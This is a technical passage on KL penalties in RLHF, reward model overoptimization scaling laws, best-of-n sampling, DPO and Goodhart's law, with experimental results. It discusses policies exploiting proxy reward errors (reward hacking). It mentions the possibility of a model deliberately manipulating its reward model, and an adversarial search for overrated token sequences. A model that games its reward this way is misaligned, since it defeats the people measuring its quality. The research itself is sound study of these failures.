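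Their alternative uses the sampled text only as context. At each position it computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, then sums the divergences across positions. In the two-token case this gives 0.144 whichever token is sampled. On the film reviews it gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11. The method adds little computation because sampling already requires the policy's probability for every token.

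### Why a correct estimate can give a wrong gradient

Training requires the gradient of the divergence with respect to the policy's weights, and an accurate estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient. Changing the weights alters both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy produces that response. If a program adds an estimate of the divergence to the loss and differentiates it automatically, it treats the samples as fixed and misses the second effect. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in several open-source projects and in the published pseudocode of GRPO.

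Let p be the probability of the first token in the two-token case. At p = 0.5, the true divergence increases at a rate of 1.10 per unit of p. With K1 in the loss, the slope is 1/p = 2 when the first token is sampled and −2 when the second is, so the average is zero. The average of ∇ log π is zero for any policy because its probabilities sum to 1. Putting K1 in the loss therefore adds noise to the update but does not penalise divergence, whatever the value of β.

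K1 works when the program subtracts it from the reward and treats it as a fixed number, through which no gradient flows. The log-ratio then multiplies ∇ log π just as a reward would, and the average slope is ½(0.693 × 2) + ½(−0.405 × −2) = 1.10, as it should be. The same calculation for K3, and for a policy that has drifted to p = 0.99, gives:

| Estimator and place | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.99 |
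|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 1.10 | 5.69 |
| K1 in the reward | 1.10 | 5.69 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | 1.00 | 74.7 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.10 | −69.1 |

A positive slope means that the penalty pushes p down towards the reference value of 0.25. Using K3 in the loss gives exactly the slope of the swapped divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). This approximates the correct slope, that of KL(π ‖ π_ref), well while the policies are close but poorly once they move apart.

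K3 in the reward is worse, because at p = 0.99 it moves the policy further from the reference. The second token has become rare under the policy, so r is 75 when it is sampled, and the program subtracts β × 69.7 from its reward. The first token loses only β × 0.6. The update therefore makes the second token even rarer, although its probability under the reference policy is 0.75. The two K3 slopes add up to the true slope (apart from rounding), so using K3 in both places gives a correct gradient.

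An estimator can also give the correct gradient when its value is inaccurate. K2, defined as ½(log r)², averages 0.161 in the two-token case, which is too high, but its slope in the loss is the correct 1.10. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, recommend either K2 in the loss or K1 in the reward, and prove that the two are equivalent when samples come from the current policy.

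Liu and colleagues also compare how strongly each version pulls on a single response. With K1 in the reward, the pull is β times the log-ratio and has no upper limit. With K3 in the loss, it is β × (1 − π_ref/π), which never exceeds β. At a log-ratio of 10, the first pull is 10β and the second is just under β. The weaker pull seems a disadvantage in RLHF, where the penalty is there to discourage text that the policy makes much more likely than the reference model does.

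In a response with many tokens, an early token can have a small log-ratio and still lead into text that the reference policy would almost never write. To account for this, a program has to weight each token by the log-ratios of all the tokens from that point on. PPO with the penalty in the reward does this through its advantages. A token-by-token term in the loss counts only the token's own log-ratio, and Tang and Munos show that it yields at best part of the gradient. With K3, the result isn't part of the gradient of a standard divergence between whole responses. The formula for the optimum under a swapped penalty therefore describes GRPO exactly only if a response is a single step.

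Reusing a batch adds another error because the samples then come from a slightly older policy. Multiplying each token's term by the ratio of its new probability to its old one corrects this. PPO applies this ratio automatically when the penalty is inside the reward, but Liu and colleagues report that implementations with the penalty in the loss commonly omit it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines which weighting each variant of the penalty needs.

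### What the choice does in real runs

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, using a program to check its answers against the correct ones. K1 in the loss gained the least reward for a given divergence, as expected of a penalty with no effect. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar reward–KL curves, probably because the policy stayed so close to the reference that both directions of the divergence were about equal. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so that the two started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but K3 in the loss made little progress.

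Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 both in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, using RLOO throughout and setting β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss trained stably. K1 in the loss made Llama unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen unstable at 1 (the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about Qwen at 0.1). K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. The paper attributes this to bias and variance, and the two-token case suggests that it happens because the penalty lowers the policy's reward for returning to text that is more likely under the reference model.

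Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss on every evaluation. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6.21% on two sets of mathematics problems and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were unlike the training data. For Llama, the gain was larger in mathematics (15.94%) than on the science questions (3.65%).

These comparisons use the same β, but the penalties may not be equally strict. Raising β lowered scores in both versions, and the swapped divergence stayed lower with K3 in the loss, so a stricter penalty could explain part of the gap. Shah and colleagues say their measurements do not explain the gap. A further test points to the gradient as a cause. At β = 0.1, the three versions with a correct gradient (K1 in the reward, K1 in both places and K3 in both places) all beat K3 in the loss, so K3 itself was not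 the problem.

In another set of runs, the responses came from policies several updates old, a common way to save time in large-scale training. These runs were unstable without a penalty, and adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss stabilised them.

The advice to put K1 in the reward doesn't extend to standard GRPO. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, subtracted the penalty from the reward before GRPO's normalisation, and training collapsed on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters. They trace the problem to the division by the standard deviation, which makes GRPO's objective a non-linear function of the reward. For example, if all the responses to a prompt are correct, their rewards differ only in the penalties, and normalisation rescales those differences to unit standard deviation. The coefficient β then cancels out, so any positive value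 has the same effect.

Yao and colleagues normalise the rewards, then subtract β times the sum of the log-ratios from each token onwards. On the 30-billion-parameter model, this method beat both ordinary GRPO with K3 in the loss and GRPO with no penalty on all six mathematics benchmarks. On the 4-billion-parameter model, K3 in the loss was still clearly better on two of the six.

### How far this carries over to learned rewards

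Shah and colleagues, Tang and Munos, and Yao and colleagues all used rewards that came from a program's checks rather than a learned model. The algebra of the gradients is the same for both kinds of reward, so K1 in the loss applies no penalty in RLHF either. There is also no reason to expect K3 in the reward to behave better with a learned score.

The findings about the best penalty strength transfer much less well to learned rewards. When a program checks the answer, a policy that earns more reward by moving far from the reference is getting more answers right. Shah and colleagues got better scores with smaller values of β, and training with no penalty did best in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code. With a learned reward, moving far from the reference can lead to overoptimization, which their experiments were not set up to measure. Some reasoning methods now drop the penalty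 entirely, but Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used one in 2026.

Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 with RLOO against a learned reward, the score of a sentiment classifier. They compared the ordinary K1 gradient with a version based on their exact calculation at each position. Both are correct on average and differ only in noise, which is lower in the second version. Over five runs each, the less noisy version gave more consistent rewards and divergences. They then trained 18 models with each version, at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence, 76% came from the less noisy version. Because the reward was the classifier's score, this comparison shows that the less noisy version optimises the proxy more efficiently, but not that it produces better reviews.

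Brown and colleagues compared PPO with a new algorithm that builds the KL penalty into its value estimates, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and learned reward models for summarisation and dialogue. The two algorithms reached about the same proxy reward at the same KL divergence, but a separate language model used as a judge preferred the new algorithm's responses at every value of β tested. The judge compared responses on only 32 prompts per task, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that policies with the same proxy reward and KL divergence can differ in quality.

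## Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

Finding the point at which quality starts to fall requires measurements at many stages of training, with enough responses at each stage to detect a small change. When people judge the responses, every measurement needs new labels because each policy writes new text. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $242 to compare one model's responses with a baseline's on 805 instructions. A win rate from that many comparisons has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. At this price, curves for ten reward models with twenty points each would cost about $48,000, and halving the error would quadruple the cost. Careful labeling is even more expensive. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used for training.

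*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaces human labellers with a large "gold" reward model and treats its scores as the truth. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy reward model. It also scores the responses of the policy trained against the proxy, but the policy never trains on those scores. Each score takes one pass through a network, so researchers can plot as many points on a curve as they want.

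### The original experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a brief comparison added one with 6 billion. All the models had the GPT-3 architecture, and the policies had already been fine-tuned on human demonstrations.

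To make training data, Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt and always marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way and held out 10% for testing. They also tried drawing the labels at random, so that the lower-scoring response was sometimes marked as preferred, but the results were noisier.

They then shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the initial policy's average, and a negative value means that optimisation has made the policy worse than the initial one.

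The reinforcement learning runs used PPO. Most of them measured KL divergence without penalising it, and only a separate sweep included a KL penalty.

### Best-of-n sampling

Gao and colleagues also optimised against the proxy without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the answer. At n = 1 this is the same as sampling from the reference policy, and a larger n selects more strongly for a high proxy score.

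The procedure defines a new policy, whose divergence from the reference policy has a simple formula. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n such values has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n makes a response n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as the reference policy does. The log-ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the winning response, ln u averages −1/n, which gives

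KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 1.8 nats at n = 16, 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats at n = 60,000. Once n is large, each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples.

The derivation assumes that scores are continuous and responses never repeat. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the true divergence. Suppose the reference policy has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n soon picks the better one almost every time, and the true divergence can never exceed ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula's value keeps growing.

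The formula is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁹, this bound is about 0.002 nats. The formula should usually be accurate for paragraph-length answers, but it can give far too high a value for one-word answers.

One batch of samples is enough to estimate the gold reward of best-of-n for every n up to the batch size. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes an estimator that considers every possible subset of size n and averages the gold scores of the samples with the highest proxy score in each. With four samples and n = 2, there are six pairs. The top sample by proxy score has the highest proxy score in three of them, the second in two and the third in one, so their gold scores get weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. For n = 3, the top two samples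 get weights of 3/4 and 1/4, and the other two get 0.

### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For the gold reward R they found

best-of-n: R = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b·ln d).

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and can vary with the proxy. In both laws, a controls the initial gain and b controls how strongly the curve bends down. If b were zero, gold reward would rise in proportion to the square root of KL, as proxy reward does in the Gaussian calculation.

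Gao and colleagues chose these forms by experimenting with the data rather than deriving them from a theory. The second law can't be right near the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) makes the slope finite but extrapolates substantially worse. A power law, R = d(a − b·dᶜ), also has a finite slope but needs a third coefficient. The best fits gave a small c, for which dᶜ behaves much like a logarithm.

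Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the law predicted the new part of the curve well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the law to the early part of each run and compared it with the rest, but they claim a true advance prediction only for best-of-n.

The proxy scores were harder to fit. They grow roughly in line with d, but a straight line fits them poorly, and extrapolating from the early part of the curve underestimated later scores. The laws therefore describe the gold reward but not the growing gap between it and the proxy.

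### Where the curves peak

Setting the slope of each law to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, a − 2b·d = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/(2b), the location of the peak, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, a − b − b·ln d = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b·exp(a/b − 1).

The coefficients in this example are round numbers chosen for illustration, not the paper's fitted values:

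| | Best-of-n, a = 1, b = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, a = 1, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 nats (n of about 1,400) | 20 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 25 nats | 148 nats |

Whatever the coefficients, the gain falls to zero at a fixed multiple of the KL divergence at its peak, which is 4 for best-of-n and e², or about 7.4, for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n can't get that far in practice. The example curve reaches zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. At n = 60,000 it has only fallen from its peak of 1.25 to 1.16, so a best-of-n experiment usually shows at most the start of the decline.

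*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports no rise and fall in best-of-n up to n = 256, which is a KL divergence of only 4.5 nats. A curve still rising at that point could peak at a larger n.

Both peaks are broad. In the reinforcement learning example, stopping at 10 nats instead of 20 still gives a gold reward of 1.71, or 95% of the maximum, and continuing to 40 nats gives 1.66. If the law holds, a developer who misjudges the best stopping point by a factor of two loses little gold reward.

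### Larger proxies and more comparisons

To test the effect of proxy size, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. In reinforcement learning, a single value of the coefficient *a* worked for proxies of every size, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxies grew. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. The trends were approximately logarithmic, so each doubling of the proxy's parameters changed the coefficients by a similar amount. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the best gold score for a given proxy size.

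Small changes in b matter a great deal in the reinforcement learning law, because b appears inside an exponential. With a fixed at 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.4 to 1.8. At b = 0.3 the peak would be at 106 nats, with a height of 3.1. (These values too are only illustrative.)

More data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A reward model that gives both responses an equal chance of being preferred has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons the loss was 0.686, and after four passes through the same data it was 0.684. One pass through 8,000 comparisons brought it down to 0.655, so adding distinct comparisons helped more than repeating the same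 ones.

Larger reward models improved faster beyond the threshold but did not reach it much earlier. Gao and colleagues note that the latter result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be an artefact of their setup.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later supplied the missing scaling law for data. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The study ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's highest average gold reward at any n. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons.

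Their theory explains why extra data might help so slowly. Imagine that every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others. Even a perfect learner can then do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the largest of 2M normal values is on average at most σ√(2 ln 2M) above the mean. The usual ceiling of σ√(2 KL) applies as well, so the gain can't exceed the smaller of the two. Past a KL divergence of about ln 2M, moving further from the reference policy gains nothing. (The full version reduces M by a factor for how much the comparisons reveal about other prompts.)

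For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, and the tests could not distinguish between the two, although they favoured the square root for the larger proxies. The evidence for the logarithm is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The fit was also close down to 600 comparisons, which makes a threshold at 2,000 unlikely and suggests that the threshold found earlier depended on the setup.

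The theory does not explain why gold reward falls. If the proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, the theory predicts that expected gold reward will level off with further optimisation but never fall. A decline requires a proxy with more systematic errors. No policy was trained in the experiments either. They used best-of-n and a simulation of the optimum of KL-regularised training, which reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt according to the formula for π*. The two methods gave much the same results.

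Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. This looks less likely to hold when the two models are of different kinds. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used a 32-billion-parameter gold model for creative writing and trained smaller models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to pick the better of two stories, some immediately and others after writing out their reasoning.

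At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on held-out pairs more often than the judges that answered immediately. Yet when the judges were used to train policies, those that answered immediately produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. For one reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% held-out accuracy trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%. The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning, but it does show that held-out accuracy was a poor guide to choosing a judge for training.

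### Why KL cannot compare methods

The two laws can't be used to determine which method is better at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

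Almost none of the KL divergence from best-of-n comes from changes that don't affect the proxy score. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 responses is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. No policy with the same KL divergence of 5.9 nats could gain more than √(2 × 5.9), or 3.44, so best-of-n gets 94% of the maximum. Reinforcement learning changes the weights of a whole network, and many of the resulting changes in the policy have nothing to do with reward. For example, if the reference policy begins half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", a trained policy that always begins with "Sure" adds 0.69 nats, even if the choice of word doesn't affect the score from either reward model.

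Gao and colleagues point out that a well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget. OpenAI makes the same point in the phrase "not all nats are equal". In OpenAI's experience with tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n needs n of about 60,000 to reach the same KL divergence, but the two policies are not necessarily equally overoptimized.

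Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL makes reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needs a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it peaks at a higher gold score. The proxy score is an imperfect common scale because it becomes unreliable with overoptimization. Still, it seems a better axis than KL for comparing algorithms, with KL kept for comparing runs of one algorithm.

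### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without first training a reward model. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β ln [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β ln Z.

The term with Z cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, which then contains nothing but the policy and the reference policy:

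−ln σ( β ln [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β ln [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] ).

DPO uses the policy's own log-ratio in place of the reward. In its usual form, it trains on a fixed set of comparisons without sampling from the policy, so there is no separate proxy for the policy to exploit.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found a similar rise and fall. They tested DPO and two variants: IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC, which replaces it with a hinge loss. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts.

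As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell with all three losses. The 1-billion-parameter model did worst. At the same β, it moved much further from the reference policy, and it began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. With the looser constraints, models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. Gemma 2 2B showed a similar pattern on an Anthropic dialogue dataset.

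The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. Each win rate from 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so these two curves are hard to tell apart. The results do support a peak when quality is plotted against the square root of KL.

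Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the many different policies that fit a finite set of comparisons equally well. For example, there might be three possible responses and two labelers who disagree about the first two, so that each of these wins once. If the reference policy gives those two equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The loss is therefore the same whether the policy gives each of them a probability of one half, or gives them almost none and the rest to the third response, which was never compared. With real text, almost every possible response is missing from the comparisons, like the third response in this example.

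In this design, people labeled the training data but GPT-4 did the judging, so some of the fall in win rate could come from differences between human and GPT-4 preferences. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using one gold model for both the labels and the final scores, so the proxy's errors were the only source of disagreement.

### A gold model is not human intent

When one model serves both purposes, the experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. It does not measure the gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Labelers may choose responses that only appear to be good, and a gold model trained on their choices will also reward responses for appearing good.

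An example in their paper shows the problem. They ran best-of-n on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?". At n = 10, the winning answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34, as expected from overoptimization. But at n = 30,000, the winning answer was a pothole "that allows water to penetrate its cavity", with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single prompts are noisy, as they warn, but a gold curve would show this answer as an improvement.

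Errors that the gold and proxy models share are particularly hard to detect. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy learns to do the same from the gold model's labels. A policy that pads its answers then raises both scores, even though human approval might already be falling. In the creative writing experiment, the gold model agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. Yet in one of the runs it rated highly, 94% of the policy's best-rated outputs began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also used a different language model to compare stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the story from the kind that the gold model rated higher in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the result.

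A simulated judge can also hide overoptimization. Dubois and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with human labels and found that win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. When a single GPT-4 prompt provided both the training labels and the evaluation, win rates did not fall, even though GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human labelers 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). Best-of-1,024 also appeared much better than PPO, whereas the human results had shown the opposite. The decline returned when they used 13 different simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of the labels at random.

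Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent human labels make the reward model worse, and that GPT-4's labels were too consistent to reproduce this. Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with perfectly consistent labels, so label noise can't be necessary for it. But their proxy reward models were all smaller than their gold model, and the policies were optimised much further, so the proxies had other reasons to fail. The human results from Dubois and colleagues and from Stiennon and colleagues show that the rise and fall is real, but the KL divergence at which a gold curve peaks depends on the gold model and on how it labels the data.

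## Why the true score falls, and how much the KL penalty helps

The proxy reward of a response is its gold reward plus an error. Every learned proxy makes errors, but not all errors make the gold reward fall. Whether it falls, and how much a KL penalty helps, depend on how large the errors can get and whether they are related to quality.

### Independent noise

Suppose that, under the reference policy, the gold reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, with means of 0 and variances v and w. To predict the gold reward from the proxy score, subtract k times the proxy from the gold. The covariance between this remainder and the proxy is v − k(v + w), which is zero when k = v/(v + w). For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the remainder averages 0 at every proxy score. Therefore

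expected gold reward = proxy score · v / (v + w).

With v = 1 and w = 0.25, a response with a proxy score of 5 has an expected gold reward of 4. The difference of 1 is the average error at that score, because selecting for high scores also selects for positive errors. But the slope stays above zero however large w is, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold reward. Gao and colleagues prove this formula and show that it also holds approximately for other shapes of noise, if the noise stays within narrow limits.

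The same is true when reward is plotted against KL divergence. The proxy's standard deviation is √(v + w), so the optimal policy gains √(v + w) · √(2 KL) in proxy reward, and a fixed fraction of that, v/(v + w), is a gain in gold reward. Plotted against √KL, both rewards follow straight lines from the starting point, with a widening gap between them. The measured gold curves bend, so independent normal noise alone can't explain them.

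### Errors that grow away from the training data

A reward model learns from ordinary responses, and training then moves the policy towards unusual ones. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, even if extra length adds nothing beyond some point.

A small calculation shows how slight the error can be. Let x be the length of a response, in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, and assume that x is normally distributed. Let the gold reward be x − 0.1x² and the proxy reward be x. Under the reference policy the two have a correlation of 0.99, so the proxy would look excellent in a held-out test. The optimal policy at a given KL divergence has an average length of √(2 KL), and its gain in gold reward is

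√(2 KL) − 0.2 KL.

The gain in true reward peaks at 2.5, when the divergence is 12.5 nats and the average answer is five standard deviations longer than before, and falls back to zero at 50 nats. With d = √KL, the formula becomes d(1.41 − 0.2d), which has the same form as the law that fitted best-of-n sampling. The match may be a coincidence, since best-of-n does not produce exactly this policy, but the example shows that a mild curve in the true reward is enough to make the true score rise and then fall.

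Gao and colleagues interpret their two fitted coefficients with a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which divides Goodhart's law into four categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Expected effect on the gold curve |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy includes noise unrelated to quality | A lower a, so a slower gain |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds for ordinary text fails for unusual text | A higher b, so a stronger downward bend |
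| Causal | The proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without causing it | Like regressional |
| Adversarial | The policy deliberately manipulates the proxy | None in these experiments |

Length can also illustrate the causal category. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to favour long answers, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative. For the adversarial category, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for deliberate manipulation, and warned that their laws might not hold for models capable of it.

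On this reading, the gap between the proxy reward's slope and a measures how much reward is lost to noise. Extremal errors account for most of b and for the eventual fall in the true score. Since b declines smoothly as reward models get larger, larger models would then stay accurate further from their training data.

The division between the two coefficients is only approximate. Proxy reward did not follow a straight line closely, so it has no single slope to compare with a. In the reinforcement learning law, the coefficients also depend on the unit of KL divergence. Converting from nats to bits rescales d, and because the law contains ln d, the new a depends on both the old a and the old b. Changing the unit does not mix the coefficients in the best-of-n law.

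### Rare but very large errors

Rare but extremely large errors can also do damage. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. Financial returns are a common example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

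Their construction starts with a high threshold t and a constant c. It raises the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, and scales down the probability of everything else to compensate. Each of the boosted responses scores more than t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln [1 / P(score > t)].

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as the threshold rises. For c = 10, the costs for three kinds of tail are:

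| Probability of a score above x | Cost at t = 1,000 | Cost at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, x⁻³ | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| Exponential, exp(−x) | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |
| Standard normal | 5,000 nats | 5 million nats |

With the power law, a policy at the higher threshold gives one of the extreme responses once in 100,000 answers and otherwise behaves as before, yet its average proxy reward rises by about 15. True quality can hardly change, because a normally distributed gold reward can rise by at most σ√(2 KL), which is about 0.02 standard deviations at 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning unlimited proxy reward with no more true value than the starting model. This part of their theory does not assume that errors are independent of quality. It applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and choosing the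 right next-token probabilities can produce any distribution over finished texts.

Such policies exist, but training may not find them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the penalised objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on the path of training. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could allow true value to grow as well. They are more worried about runs that hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. In such a run, the way to increase the reward that adds the least divergence is to make the errors larger, and quality falls before the errors become less frequent.

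A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but it can misrepresent the goal. For example, if a developer rewards a stock-trading agent for profit and clips that reward, the agent has no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

### When errors are independent of quality

Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are also independent of quality. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by

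exp[(gold + error)/β] = exp(gold/β) · exp(error/β).

If gold reward and error are independent under the reference policy, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of gold rewards. The policy gets the same average gold reward as if it had trained on the gold reward alone with the same β, and that average never falls as β shrinks. Kwa and colleagues prove that this average grows without limit as β approaches zero if the gold reward has no upper limit and both the gold reward and the error are light-tailed.

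The errors can still use up most of the KL divergence. Suppose the gold reward has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy mistakenly gives 10 extra points to one response in 1,000, regardless of quality. This mistake reduces the optimal policy's gain in gold reward at 2 nats from 2 to 0.63, because more than a third of the policy's responses are now overrated, and most of the divergence comes from making those responses common.

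Best-of-n does worse in this example as n grows:

| KL divergence | n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 nats | 100 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 5.9 nats | 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 7.0 nats | 3,000 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

With 100 samples, the batch usually contains no overrated response, and best-of-n picks a good one. With 3,000, it almost always contains one, and best-of-n picks it over every better response. Rare, large independent errors can therefore make the gold reward fall, but whether they do depends on the optimisation method. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for a policy that accepts any response above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually brings true value back to its starting average.

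### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Both scored sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama responses looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail, but random tokens are not very representative of what a policy writes.

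They then searched for token sequences that Starling overrated, using a method designed to find attacks on chatbots. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Ordinary selection for high scores would raise it far more at the same divergence.

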